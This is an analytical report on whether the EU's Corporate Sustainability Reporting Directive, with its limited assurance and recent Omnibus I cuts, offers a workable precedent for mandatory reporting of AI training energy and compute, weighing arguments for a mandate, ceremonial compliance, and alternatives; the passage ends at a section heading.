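# EU sustainability reporting with limited assurance as a precedent for mandatory reporting of AI training energy and compute

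## The CSRD, limited assurance, and training energy and compute

The Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD), EU Directive 2022/2464, requires certain large companies to publish a yearly statement on how they affect the environment and people, and on how environmental and social change may affect their own finances. An outside assurer, usually an audit firm, must check the statement to a level called limited assurance. The first companies reported in 2025, on financial year 2024.

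Developers of large AI models face calls to publish comparable figures, above all on the electricity and computation they use to train a model. The CSRD is a useful precedent because it requires companies to report physical quantities, including energy and emissions, to a common standard and with an outside check. A similar duty on AI developers might produce reliable figures, but it might also produce ceremonial reporting, meaning documents that satisfy the law without giving users dependable information or changing what developers do. Few authors have made this comparison directly, so much of the evidence comes from corporate reporting and applies to AI only by analogy.

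### What a company reports

The CSRD entered into force on 5 January 2023, according to *Final adoption of Omnibus I Directive simplifying CSRD and CSDDD* by the law firm CMS. It replaced the Non-Financial Reporting Directive of 2014, which covered large listed companies, banks and insurers with more than 500 employees. Under the old rules, a company could choose its own reporting framework, and the auditor only had to confirm that a statement existed, unless national law required more. One manufacturer could report energy use for its whole group while a competitor reported it only for its European factories, and both would have complied.

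The CSRD added a common rulebook, the European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS). EFRAG, a non-profit association that advises the European Commission on reporting standards, drafts them, and the Commission turns them into law. The original 2023 set has two general standards and ten on topics ranging from climate, pollution and water to workforce and business conduct. Accountancy Europe's *Omnibus explained* (2026), a factsheet from the federation of Europe's accountancy bodies, lists what a statement contains: the business model and strategy, targets and progress towards them, who in management is responsible, policies, pay incentives tied to sustainability, due diligence, and the company's main adverse impacts and risks. Much of this is prose, but the standards break it all down into datapoints, each a single number or piece of text.

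The climate standard contains the figures that matter most for a comparison with AI. A company for which climate is a relevant topic reports its total annual energy consumption in megawatt-hours and its total annual greenhouse gas emissions in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. If the company trains AI models, the energy total includes the electricity for training along with the electricity for everything else it does.

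Companies report only some of the datapoints in the ESRS, and they decide which topics to cover by a test called double materiality. The test is "double" because the law requires a company to give the information necessary to understand both its "impacts on sustainability matters" and how those matters affect its own "development, performance and position". The company lists its impacts, risks and opportunities. It then judges how severe and how likely each impact is, whether harmful or beneficial, and how large and how likely the financial effect of each risk or opportunity is. It sets a cut-off and reports on any topic that passes for either its impacts or its financial effects.

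A data-centre operator might cool its machines with water from a dry river basin. Its water bill may be trivial next to its electricity bill, so an investor might never ask about it. But if the water use seriously affects other users of the river, that alone makes water a topic for the statement. A rule that covered only the company's finances, as some reporting standards outside the EU do, could let the operator leave water out.

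The materiality test has a weakness: each company applies it to itself, so two similar companies can weigh the same facts differently and publish different sets of figures. The European Commission's 2026 revision of the ESRS gives companies more discretion in applying the test. In the explanatory memorandum to *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) .../... amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2772* (2026), the Commission explains that companies may now work "top-down", without assessing every impact, and that apart from defined exceptions they "shall not" report information that is not material. Under EFRAG's softer draft, companies were "not required to" report it. A duty on AI developers to report training energy and compute could avoid the problem of self-assessment, because the law would specify the figures and developers would not choose which topics to report.

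Emissions need one more piece of vocabulary. The ESRS sort them into three scopes, a scheme from the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a private accounting standard that most large companies already used:

- Scope 1 covers emissions from sources the company itself owns or controls, such as the diesel generators that back up a data centre.
- Scope 2 covers emissions from making the energy the company buys, which for a data centre mostly means electricity from the grid.
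- Scope 3 covers the rest of the value chain, from the factories that made the chips to the use that customers make of the product.

The 2023 standards require companies to calculate Scope 2 emissions in two ways, once from the average emissions of the local grid and once from the contracts and certificates for renewable power they have bought. The second figure can approach zero even if the machines use as much electricity as before. This is one reason to ask companies for their energy use in megawatt-hours as well as their emissions.

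The scope in which electricity is counted depends on who controls the equipment. If an AI developer trains a model on machines rented from a cloud company, the electricity normally counts in the cloud company's Scope 2 and the developer's Scope 3. Scope 3 figures tend to rest on estimates and whatever data suppliers choose to share. The revised ESRS let a company use either financial control or operational control to set its reporting boundary, which determines the activities a figure includes. The European Commission made this change to bring the ESRS closer to global standards, but two companies in the EU with identical rental contracts may now lawfully put the same electricity in different scopes.

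### The phases, the delay and Omnibus I

The original plan brought companies in by size over several years, starting with those that the 2014 directive already covered, but the EU changed it within the first year of reporting. On 26 February 2025, while many of the first statements were still unpublished, the Commission proposed a package of cuts to sustainability law. The EU quickly adopted one part of it, the "stop-the-clock" directive, which postponed by two years the duties of every EU company that had not yet started reporting. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission adopts “quick fix” for companies already conducting corporate sustainability reporting*, which reprints the Commission's announcement, the postponement did not cover the "wave one" companies that were already reporting. The Commission's "quick fix" let these companies continue to omit, for financial years 2025 and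 2026, some of the harder datapoints that they had been allowed to omit in the first year.

The lasting change came a year later, when the European Parliament and Council adopted *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026), generally known as Omnibus I, on 24 February 2026. It entered into force on 18 March, and member states have until 19 March 2027 to write it into national law. From financial year 2027, the CSRD applies only to companies with both more than 1,000 employees on average and more than €450 million in net turnover. The table compares the original plan with the present one.

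| Companies | Original first report | After the delay and Omnibus I |
|---|---|---|
| Large listed companies, banks and insurers with more than 500 employees | 2025, on financial year 2024 | Began on time; those at or below either new threshold leave from financial year 2027, or earlier if their member state allows it |
| Other large companies (at least two of: 250 employees, €50 million turnover, €25 million balance sheet) | 2026, on financial year 2025 | 2028, on financial year 2027, and only those above both new thresholds |
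| Listed small and medium-sized companies | 2027, on financial year 2026 | No duty |
| Groups with a parent outside the EU | 2029, on financial year 2028 | Same date, with higher turnover thresholds |

The directive sets thresholds rather than a number of companies, so the share removed from its scope can only be estimated. XBRL's *CSRD revisions and digital reporting update from the European Commission*, from the non-profit organisation behind the main digital format for company reports, puts the cut at about 85 percent and the remainder at around 6,500 companies, which implies some 43,000 before. Nexio Projects' *Omnibus I is finalised* (2026), from a consultancy, gives roughly 80 percent, and figures of 90 percent also circulate. The 80 percent figure is probably left over from the Commission's proposal of February 2025, for which the Commission used it. That proposal had the same 1,000-employee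 threshold but a much lower financial one. The higher financial threshold in the final text should have removed more companies, so 85 to 90 percent seems the safer estimate.

Summaries also disagree about the relief for companies that had already begun to report, but the text of Omnibus I settles the matter. These companies must report for financial years 2024 to 2026, though each member state may choose to exempt some of them for 2025 and 2026. The exemption can cover any company that does not exceed both the new turnover and employee thresholds, so a bank with €2 billion in turnover and 800 staff qualifies. Companies that don't meet the new thresholds leave the regime for good from financial year 2027. Until then, two similar banks in different member states can have different duties for the same year. Anyone who tracks the first group of companies over time will therefore find gaps caused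 by national politics rather than by the companies themselves.

Most leading AI developers have their headquarters outside the EU, so the table's row on non-EU groups is particularly relevant. Such a group comes into scope if it earns more than €450 million in the EU in each of two consecutive years and has an EU subsidiary or branch with more than €200 million in turnover. There is no employee threshold for the group. ESG Today's *Omnibus Cuts Non-EU Companies in the Scope of CSRD* reports an EFRAG estimate that about 1,200 non-EU companies remain in scope, down from about 10,000. The content of their reports has not been settled. EFRAG has been working on a separate standard for them, but on 3 December 2026 Business Quarter's *Europe reconsiders overseas sustainability reporting requirements* reported that EFRAG was examining alternative arrangements after a consultation.

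Omnibus I did more than shrink the list of companies, and several of its smaller changes would matter to anyone drafting a law for AI:

- It cancelled the plan for sector-specific standards. The Commission may still offer guidance by sector, but no industry will have binding metrics of its own under the ESRS.
- It wrote into the directive a right to omit know-how and technological information that would qualify as a trade secret. A company that relies on this has to disclose that it has done so, and has to reconsider the omission every year.
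- It gave suppliers with up to 1,000 employees a right to refuse requests for data beyond what a short voluntary standard contains. Companies can fill the holes with estimates.

An AI developer could well argue that the compute used to train a new model is the kind of technological information that the second of these changes protects. Nobody has had to test that argument under the CSRD, because the ESRS have no datapoint for training compute.

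The standards themselves are also shorter. The draft that EFRAG delivered on 2 December 2025 had 61 percent fewer mandatory datapoints. EFRAG expected it to save companies 34 percent of their reporting costs on average, or about 44 percent including their suppliers' savings, although the European Commission points out that these estimates describe the draft and not the final text. The Commission adopted the revised ESRS on 3 July 2026, and they appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 21 September, according to *Navigating the revised ESRS* by the audit firm Forvis Mazars.

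The revised standards entered into force on 10 November 2026, according to XBRL's *Revised ESRS become law*, and companies must use them from financial year 2027. For financial year 2026, companies can use either the old version or the new one, so the statements published in 2027 will be split between the two. Machine-readable labels for each datapoint would let users extract the same figure from thousands of statements, but companies don't have to apply them until the Commission adopts detailed rules. EFRAG planned to deliver its final set of labels by the end of 2026.

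### Limited and reasonable assurance

Assurance means that someone independent of the company examines a report and states a conclusion about it. An ordinary financial audit provides reasonable assurance. The CSRD requires limited assurance, which takes less work and supports a weaker conclusion. The Committee of European Auditing Oversight Bodies (CEAOB), made up of the EU's national audit regulators, issued guidelines on limited assurance in September 2024. *CEAOB guidelines on limited assurance on sustainability reporting*, a summary by the Hungarian chamber of auditors (MKVK), describes limited assurance as using "less extensive procedures" to look for material misstatements. A misstatement is material if it could change a decision that a reader makes based on the report.

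A limited assurance engagement goes roughly like this:

1. The assurer learns how the company works and how it puts its figures together, and marks the disclosures where a serious error seems likely.
2. The assurer makes enquiries, which means asking the people who compiled the figures what they did and where the data came from.
3. The assurer runs analytical checks. Does this year's electricity figure fit with last year's, with output, with the number of sites? Do the parts add up to the total?
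4. If something looks wrong, the assurer digs further until the doubt goes away or the company corrects the figure.
5. The assurer writes a conclusion in the negative form, with the words "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest that the statement is materially wrong.

In a limited assurance engagement, the assurer usually does little to test the company's internal controls, such as routines that stop someone from typing a meter reading into the wrong column, or to trace individual numbers back to bills and meters. Reasonable assurance includes enough of both to support a positive opinion that the report is right in all material respects. According to Ciferi, an online glossary for auditors, the assurer in a limited engagement starts by assessing risk for a disclosure as a whole, while in a reasonable one the assurer separately assesses the risks that the figure is, for example, incomplete,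 inaccurate or in the wrong year.

For example, a company might report using 500 gigawatt-hours of electricity when the true figure is 600, because it left one site out of its spreadsheet. Under limited assurance, if last year's total included the site, the analytical check would show an unexplained drop and the assurer would ask about it. If the site is new, this year's total would look much like last year's, and the error could well go unnoticed. Under reasonable assurance, the assurer would test completeness directly, perhaps by comparing the spreadsheet with the company's property register and power supply contracts, and would have a good chance of finding the missing site. The amount of work done for limited assurance also varies, so one firm may do much more than another before signing the same conclusion.

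The European Parliament and Council define the assurer's task under the CSRD as giving an opinion on whether the sustainability statement complies with the directive and the ESRS, on the process by which the company decided what to report, and on the separate disclosures that EU rules on green investment require. A single conclusion covers all of this. The revised ESRS likewise specify that "fair presentation", the requirement that a report give a true overall picture, applies to the statement as a whole and not to each datapoint. The assurer's signature provides less assurance about any single number, such as energy use in megawatt-hours, than its place at the end of the statement suggests.

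The CSRD as passed in 2022 treated limited assurance as a first step. The Commission was to adopt standards for reasonable assurance by October 2028 if it found this feasible for auditors and companies. Omnibus I deleted that provision "to avoid an increase in the costs of assurance", according to its recitals. *Consultation on sustainability reporting assurance standards opens* (Sustainability Online, 2026) reports that when the Commission opened a consultation on assurance in November 2026, it defended limited assurance as proportionate for companies and as still leaving disclosures open to independent scrutiny. Bringing back the move to reasonable assurance would now require new legislation.

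Omnibus I moved the Commission's deadline for adopting a limited assurance standard from 1 October 2026 to 1 July 2027. Until then, assurers work from national rules, general international standards and the CEAOB's non-binding guidelines. The lack of a harmonised standard has added to companies' difficulties, according to the recitals to Omnibus I, and companies had complained about how assurers worked. The consultation on the CEAOB's technical advice and its proposed changes to an existing international standard runs until 18 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *Corporate sustainability reports face scrutiny as EU drafts oversight standards* (2026). So at least the first two rounds of CSRD statements, and very probably the third, will have been assured before the EU has a binding standard for assurance. Poor results from those rounds would be evidence about limited assurance without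 a common method, which differs slightly from limited assurance as the law intended it.

ISSA 5000, which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) published in November 2024, is the international model for the future EU standard. A European Commission (2024) letter asking the CEAOB for advice set out a plan to take ISSA 5000, add what EU law needs, and cut what contradicts EU law or belongs only to reasonable assurance. According to the IAASB's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), the standard combines an older general assurance standard with one for greenhouse gas statements, and covers an engagement from the decision to accept the client to the wording of the report. Partly in response to European concerns, the IAASB included more detailed requirements on how the assurer should examine a company's choice of what to report, including double materiality. The standard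 applies to periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026, which for most companies means financial year 2027, when the revised ESRS also become compulsory.

ISSA 5000 covers both limited and reasonable assurance in one text and marks the paragraphs that apply to only one with an L or an R. The limited assurance requirements run to 38 pages and the reasonable assurance requirements to 39. These page counts somewhat understate the difference between the levels, because much of it is in the amount of checking. The rules describe kinds of procedure and leave that amount largely to the assurer's judgement.

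The most relevant feature of ISSA 5000 for AI is that the IAASB designed it to work with any reporting framework that supplies "suitable criteria", meaning rules clear enough that a figure can be right or wrong under them. The ESRS supply such criteria for corporate energy use. An assurer could in principle also apply ISSA 5000 to an AI developer's training figures, though the IAASB does not propose this. Someone would first have to define what those figures include.

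### Training compute and training energy

To train an AI model, a developer runs a large body of data through it many times, slightly adjusting the model's internal numbers, called parameters, after each batch. Each adjustment takes an enormous number of additions and multiplications. Training compute is the total number of these operations, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. For example, 10^25 FLOP is a 1 followed by 25 zeros.

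Training energy is the electricity that the same work uses, measured in megawatt-hours or gigawatt-hours. As a rough example, ten thousand chips that each complete 400 trillion useful operations a second would perform 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days. If each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the job uses a little over 10 gigawatt-hours, about what three thousand European homes use in a year. Chips that do twice the work per unit of electricity would halve the training energy without changing the training compute. So neither figure can be estimated from the other without knowing the hardware and how well the developer used it.

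Regulators want the compute figure mainly as an early, rough indication of what a model may be able to do. When developers use similar methods, models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, and a developer can estimate the total before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model. This makes compute a convenient trigger for further duties, and the EU AI Act presumes "systemic risk" when training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The measure is crude because better algorithms reach the same ability with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold captures weaker models over time. Developers can also improve a model by having it use more compute when it answers, which the training figure doesn't include.

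The energy figure is useful to different people, mainly climate officials and grid planners. Climate officials can estimate the emissions from training by multiplying the energy used by the grid's emissions per unit of electricity. Grid planners need to know whether a region can supply a given load at a given hour. A yearly total in gigawatt-hours is of limited help with that, because they need the peak demand in megawatts and the location. A reporting duty designed for climate officials would probably not meet grid planners' needs, and the ESRS, which require annual company totals, were designed with climate uses in mind.

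Another mismatch is that an ESRS energy figure covers a company over a financial year, while a training figure covers a model. The group's financial accounts already determine which subsidiaries the ESRS figure includes. Training may start in one financial year and finish in the next, may run in data centres that other companies own, and usually follows experiments and abandoned attempts that a developer might or might not count. The ESRS contain no rule for where a model's training begins and ends, so a law for AI developers would have to supply one.

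## Three views of the CSRD as a model for AI reporting

People disagree about whether an AI reporting law modeled on the CSRD would be worthwhile. Some researchers expect a mandate to produce reliable figures. An older body of theory, developed with schools, hospitals and auditors in mind, gives reasons to expect compliance for show instead. Trade associations and some other researchers prefer a different policy instrument or none. These groups overlap, and several critics of the present rules want stricter ones.

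### The case for a mandate

Supporters of a mandate point to how little developers disclose voluntarily. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov et al., 2025) classified 754 notable AI models from 2010 to early 2025 by what an outsider could learn about their environmental impact. Disclosure was "direct" if the developer reported energy use or emissions, and "indirect" if the developer published the training compute or the model itself, which lets others make an estimate. Until 2018, no developer reported energy use or emissions, and 17 percent of models came with enough information for an estimate. Disclosure then improved, and direct disclosure peaked in 2022 at 10 percent of that year's notable models. It fell steeply once chatbots became a commercial business. By the first quarter of 2025, most new models again came with no usable information.

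Disclosure is no better among the most popular models. Luccioni and colleagues also looked at the 20 models with the most traffic in May 2025 on OpenRouter, a service through which programmers send requests to many companies' models. One had direct disclosure and three had indirect. Models with no disclosure handled 84 percent of the text. OpenRouter carries only a small part of the world's AI use, so this share may differ elsewhere.

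More than a year later, Raimonde and Maxwell (2026) reported in *AI Giants Are Quiet on Climate in Sign of Post-ESG Wall Street* that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest developers, were preparing to sell shares to the public but still had not disclosed their greenhouse gas emissions or published a sustainability report. Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft all report their emissions. Ioannis Ioannou of the London Business School, who studies sustainability in corporate strategy, told the reporters that the AI companies "should absolutely be disclosing".

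When developers publish no figures, other people supply their own, often by applying an old number to things it was never meant to describe. One famous claim is that training an AI model emits as much carbon dioxide as five cars do in their lifetimes. It comes from a 2019 study led by Emma Strubell, who also co-wrote *Misinformation by Omission*. The figure, 284 tonnes, was for an automated search for the best model design, which takes a lot of computation and which developers seldom run. The study's estimate for the smallest training job was under 12 kilograms. Journalists nevertheless repeated the larger figure as the emissions from training AI in general. It is far too high for most models, but it is also far too low for the biggest ones. Meta reports 11,390 tonnes for its Llama 3 family, about 40 times as much.

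Another common claim, about using models rather than training them, is that a ChatGPT request takes ten times the energy of a Google search. Luccioni and colleagues traced it to a 2023 remark by the chairman of Google's parent company, who had no connection to OpenAI. Someone then combined the remark with a figure for search that Google had published in 2009 to get 3 watt-hours per request. In a sample of 100 news articles on ChatGPT's energy use, 53 repeated the claim or the 3 watt-hour figure, and only 5 called for caution or more transparency.

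Supporters of a mandate argue that developers could replace such guesses at little cost because they already hold the data. *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (Bahi, Ourici and Gasmi, 2026) proposes that regulators in the EU and the United States require energy disclosure for every training run above 10^23 FLOP. A developer can tell from its training logs whether a run crosses that threshold, and can report the energy without revealing the model's design. The threshold is one-hundredth of the level at which the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk. On the hardware in the earlier example, a run of that size would use about 100 megawatt-hours, so the rule would apply well beyond the handful of companies at the frontier.

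Bahi and colleagues would also require operators of services that answer more than 10 million queries a day to report electricity use and emissions every quarter. These reports would include power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. Everyone would follow one protocol, modelled on the GRI Standards that many companies use for voluntary sustainability reports. The researchers say that both thresholds are their own proposals and that they took no measurements themselves. They want the training threshold to cover large runs and exempt small experiments, but they do not say how many runs would fall on either side.

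A shared protocol would also resolve discrepancies that can arise even when everyone reports in good faith. Luccioni and colleagues list 520 megawatt-hours for the training of BLOOM, an open model from 2022, while Bahi and colleagues list 433. The gap is about the size one would expect if only the higher figure included cooling and other overheads. Both could be right, but a reader who compared either with another developer's figure could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

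*Misinformation by Omission* comes closer than most work on AI to treating the CSRD as a model. It calls for adding requirements on the use of AI to the ESRS climate standard. Companies that build AI, run data centres or make chips would face stricter duties, including reporting by model and by physical site. Luccioni and colleagues also want new assurance standards, because existing ones don't suit computation spread over many sites and suppliers. They accept that formal standards may take years and would use rougher methods in the meantime. To enforce the rules, they suggest that access to stock markets and public funding could depend on compliance. *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (2026) also calls for accurate reporting, but at the level of hardware components, arguing that company-wide sustainability reports are too broad to show the details of computing.

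Supporters of the CSRD also believe that companies get better at reporting once they have to do it. *Research sheds light onto companies' first year sustainability disclosures*, a review by the law organisation Frank Bold of 100 early statements, concludes that the directive has already pushed reporting "beyond box-ticking". If companies do improve this way, a poor first round of AI reports would not be a reason to drop the requirement.

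The decline in disclosure after 2022 is good evidence that voluntary reporting weakens when models become commercially valuable, but much weaker evidence that a company that would rather publish nothing will publish accurate numbers once the law requires disclosure.

### The case that reports would be ceremonial

*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) is the classic account of how an organisation can comply with a rule and carry on as before. Meyer and Rowan asked why modern organisations have so many departments, policies and procedures when researchers kept finding that daily work ignored them. The usual explanation was that formal structure coordinates work, and they added that organisations also adopt a structure because society regards it as proper. This earns them legitimacy, which brings money and protection from blame whether or not the structure achieves anything.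 For example, a company's plans look prudent to investors if they come with an econometric analysis, even if nobody reads or believes it. If the plans fail, managers can point to the analysis as proof that they took care.

An organisation's formal structure often conflicts with its work, because rules are general and work is full of exceptions. Close inspection would expose the conflict, so organisations let the work diverge from the formal structure, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Managers delegate tasks to professionals and don't supervise them closely. They keep goals vague and avoid collecting data on results, so that hospitals, for instance, "treat, not cure, patients". Everyone involved relies on what Meyer and Rowan call a logic of confidence, the assumption that other people are doing their jobs properly. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies, boards and government departments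 also accept credentials and broad categories at face value, since this is more stable for them than real inspection.

Meyer and Rowan did not consider this fraud. They thought people in a decoupled organisation could work hard and honestly, and they took no position on whether the arrangement is bad for society overall.

The theory comes from work on schools and hospitals, so it applies to AI only by analogy, but the analogy is easy to draw. A developer under a reporting duty would appoint a sustainability team, hire an assurer and publish a statement, and each step would make it look responsible. The engineers who plan training runs might never open the statement. The developer might calculate the energy figure by multiplying the hours the chips ran by the power rating on the manufacturer's data sheet, and nobody would have much reason to check the result against a meter reading.

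The same theory suggests where the prediction might fail. Decoupling is easiest where outsiders struggle to judge what an organisation produces. Meyer and Rowan observe that customers and governments can inspect a car, and a court can find it defective, but a high school graduate is harder to discredit. Electricity use is easy to check because a meter records it, but what counts as "training" is a matter of judgement. Powerful organisations also try to write their own practices into the rules that govern them. If the largest developers helped to draft the definition of training energy, they could choose a narrow one and fully comply with it.

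In *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997), Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, observed that since the early 1980s people in Britain and North America had begun to audit hospitals, teaching, product quality and environmental performance as well as accounts. He attributed this growth mainly to political demands for accountability and control rather than to evidence of what audits achieve. An auditor cannot easily tell whether a hospital heals people or a university teaches them well, so the auditor examines the organisation's own systems for monitoring quality, and the organisation builds systems that are easy to examine. A favourable opinion reassures the public even though the auditor has never directly checked what the public cares about.

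Limited assurance under the CSRD is open to this criticism because the assurer seldom traces a figure back to a meter. But Power's argument is stronger against audits of teaching quality than against audits of quantities that an instrument can record, and much of it would not apply to an assurer who read the meter. His critics also wanted a better account of how the effects of auditing persist and change. Power (2024), in *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, responds with a model in which the audit trail, the records people keep so that someone can check them later, gradually shapes the organisation.

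More (2026) applies the idea to the CSRD itself in *Substantive or Symbolic ESG Accountability?*, using the term "regulation-induced decoupling" for a gap caused by the design of a law rather than by the behaviour of companies. On this account, the 2026 cuts to the CSRD let a company omit its most awkward impacts and still satisfy every technical rule, because the law now covers fewer companies, requires less data from suppliers and applies a less strict test of materiality. More presents this as a hypothesis for others to test.

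Thomas Le Goff (2025) objects in *The unsuitability of existing regulations to reach sustainable AI* that the AI Act's documentation duties concentrate on the computing resources used to build a model. They largely ignore inference (running the finished model for users), which often takes a large share of the total energy. The Act leaves most other environmental measures to voluntary codes. Le Goff thinks the CSRD could help in principle by showing investors and customers which companies do better. He doubts that it will, because companies may report incomplete or inconsistent data and because, he writes, the directive imposes no sanctions. The claim about sanctions is too strong, since EU accounting law requires member states to set penalties, but enforcement therefore depends on national governments.

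His point about inference is a problem for any reporting duty limited to training, because a developer could report its training energy precisely and still mislead readers about its total consumption. Le Goff still wants AI regulation worldwide to include transparency on emissions, water and materials, and he takes the environmental assessments published by Google and the French developer Mistral as proof that public pressure works. He also warns that industry may capture the bodies that write technical standards, much as Meyer and Rowan would predict.

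A small study gives some idea of what decoupling could look like in companies that use AI. For *How Do Companies Manage the Environmental Sustainability of AI?*, Sampatsing, Vos and colleagues (2025) interviewed 11 people at 10 organisations in the Netherlands. Six said that the CSRD had driven sustainability reporting, mainly in larger companies. Yet only one of the 11 monitored AI's environmental effects, and six reported no action to reduce them. Sampatsing and colleagues suggest that current regulation is not very effective here. But the interviews took place between April and June 2024, before the AI Act was in force and before any company had published a CSRD statement, so the study can't count as a test of either law.

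Maximilian Müller, an accounting researcher at the University of Cologne, is more hopeful. In *CSRD-reporting*, he sets three conditions for the directive's data to be useful to investors. Companies must not have so much discretion over materiality that their reports stop being comparable. The standard-setter must have chosen datapoints that investors need. Implementation must be credible, because weak enforcement or limited assurance could undermine trust in the numbers. In the first statements from Europe's largest listed companies, many corrected earlier emissions figures, which he reads as a sign of improving data, but few obtained reasonable assurance.

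An AI law that named the figures to report would meet the first of Müller's conditions. It is less certain to meet the second. Emissions are among the most common searches on a platform for CSRD reports that Müller co-founded, but this doesn't show whether anyone would base a decision on the energy used to train one model. His third condition applies to AI unchanged. He advises companies to obtain reasonable assurance for their most important datapoints, which may be easier for AI developers than for most companies, since a law could require as few as two numbers per model.

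### The case for another instrument, or none

Business groups have made some of their most specific objections in California. In January 2025, state assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill, AB 222. The original text required AI developers to publicly report the energy they use to train a model, according to the California Assembly Committee on Utilities and Energy's *AB 222* (2025). The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) describes a more detailed version. Before selling access to a model, a developer would have to request usage data from every data centre involved and publish an estimate, in megawatt-hours, of the total energy used to develop it. Data-centre operators would separately file yearly figures with the California Energy Commission, including the energy they had used to develop such models.

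Environmental groups, including the Sierra Club, supported the bill. An analysis for the California Assembly lists the technology trade association TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce among its opponents. *Misguided data center regulations would pull the plug on California digital competitiveness*, from the Bay Area Council, a business association, argues that reporting detailed figures on how much energy goes to which purpose could force developers to disclose proprietary information and so make them less competitive. The council welcomed an amendment that allowed operators to report aggregate figures, which suggests that it objected more to the level of detail than to reporting itself.

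Reported energy use could give away a developer's secrets. A rival who knows which chips the developer uses can work out the training compute from the energy, and might then guess the model's size and the amount of training data. A series of such figures could show whether the developer improved its models through bigger training runs or better methods. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it left the training compute and hardware out of the technical report, citing competition and safety. The safety argument is that details of how to build a powerful model may help people who would build one carelessly or misuse it.

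Luccioni and colleagues reply that other competitive industries are open. Food companies print ingredient lists, and healthcare providers disclose prices and side effects. The comparison with food is only partly convincing. An ingredient list leaves out most of the recipe, and a developer's total yearly energy use would leave out even more, but a figure for a single model comes closer to revealing the recipe's quantities. Bahi and colleagues' proposal protects the model's design but not its approximate scale, which developers may also consider secret.

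Opponents also cite costs and jobs. LAist, a Los Angeles news outlet, reports that California's governor was reluctant to impose requirements on data centres "without understanding the full impact on businesses and the consumers of their technology". Technology groups planned to argue that new rules could lead to job losses in the state. Bauer-Kahan's bill stalled in 2025, and she said she would return to it. Comstock's *Polls show voters are turning sharply against data centers* describes an industry group that spent roughly $60,000 in 2026 lobbying against nearly every Californian bill to regulate data centres. The EU also cited costs when it cut back the CSRD, so the precedent gives opponents some support.

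The argument about cost is strongest for small developers. Raza, Zarubiieva and colleagues (2026) present this argument and then answer it in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. A large company can manage the work of measuring and reporting, but an independent researcher may have no way to do it, so a reporting duty could concentrate AI development in the companies that already dominate. They also consider the argument for doing nothing, which is that data centres use about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity and officials with limited attention might achieve more by focusing on transport or heavy industry. They answer that growth matters more than the present share, and cite the International Energy Agency's projection that data centres' consumption will rise from about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 to 945 in 2030.

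Confidential filing is one of several options for anyone who accepts some of these objections but still wants information. A regulator receives the figure for each model and publishes only totals, much as the amended Californian bill would have allowed for data centres. This protects secrets fairly well and lets officials follow up on unusual figures. But it would do little about the misinformation that worries Luccioni and colleagues, because journalists and researchers would still have no figure for any particular model.

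Metering at the data centre is another option. The operator already has a meter and an electricity bill, so the total is hard to get badly wrong, and grid planners can use it to see where the load is. But a meter alone can't separate a training run from the other work in the building. To do that, the operator needs the developer's records, or at least a list of which machines the developer rented and when.

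Governments can also make their own estimates. A bill before the California Senate would have the state's Public Utilities Commission assess trends in data-centre load in the 2027 edition of a state energy policy report. Estimates like this, or the International Energy Agency's, may be enough for a grid planner or climate official. They place less of a burden on AI developers, but customers can't use them to find out which of two models took less energy to train.

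Raza and colleagues favour voluntary reports, at least for open models, which anyone can download and adapt. Developers would attach a short record to each model, listing the type and number of chips, how long they ran, the method of estimation, water use, the local grid's emissions and any earlier model it was built from. Software would fill in much of the record, and a public dashboard would add up the results. Raza and colleagues accept rough estimates and say they don't want "audit-grade requirements". They hope major open models will carry such reports by 2027.

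Raza and colleagues choose this design because thousands of people adapt open models, and a threshold such as 10^23 FLOP would miss nearly all of these adaptations. Small adaptations could in theory add up to more than the original training run, but the paper's example doesn't show this. It takes 146 documented adaptations of Llama 3, each using between 1 and 500 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour), and puts their total at between half and three times the 7.7 million GPU-hours of the original training. Even if every adaptation used 500 GPU-hours, the total would be 73,000, or about 1 percent of the original training. Reaching half would take at least 7,700 adaptations of that size. That many may exist, but the example doesn't count them.

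The researchers also respond to the objection that developers will underreport if nobody checks. They argue that imperfect reports are better than none, and that outsiders can use chip types and running times as a rough check for gross errors. They concede that transparency alone can't overcome the economic pressure to build larger models, and they don't oppose regulation. The bigger difficulty for their scheme is that voluntary disclosure fell after 2022.

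### Five questions of fact

Part of this disagreement is about values, such as how much secrecy a company deserves. The rest depends on questions that evidence can help to answer:

1. Has the CSRD produced better and more comparable data, as people who expect reporting to improve with practice have to believe?
2. Do existing rules already make AI developers report training energy and compute, which would leave a new duty with little to add?
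3. Can developers measure both quantities on a common definition, or does the word "training" leave so much room for choice that a figure can comply and still mislead?
4. Could an outside assurer detect a wrong figure, or would the check provide only the kind of comfort that Power describes?
5. Do people use mandated figures, and do authorities enforce the duty to publish them, so that developers have a reason to get them right?

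## Has the CSRD produced better and more comparable data?

The CSRD has done more for some aspects of data quality than for others. For yearly electricity use, coverage improves when more companies publish the figure and have it checked. The format becomes more consistent when they all use the same unit and put the figure under the same heading. The figures are comparable if they include the same things, so that a larger number means the company used more electricity. A figure is accurate if it is close to what the meters recorded. Figures that are all in megawatt-hours and under the right heading may still not be comparable, because each company could leave out a different set of sites.

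The first CSRD statements have wider coverage and a much more uniform format, but the evidence on comparability is mixed. There is very little direct evidence on accuracy, because hardly anyone outside the companies and their assurers has recalculated the figures from bills and meters.

Many reviewers of the statements have an interest in the result. Audit firms sell the assurance they assess, and campaign groups want to keep the law. Regulators have nothing to sell, but they choose many companies to examine because something looks risky, so their findings don't describe the average company.

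### More companies report, and more obtain assurance

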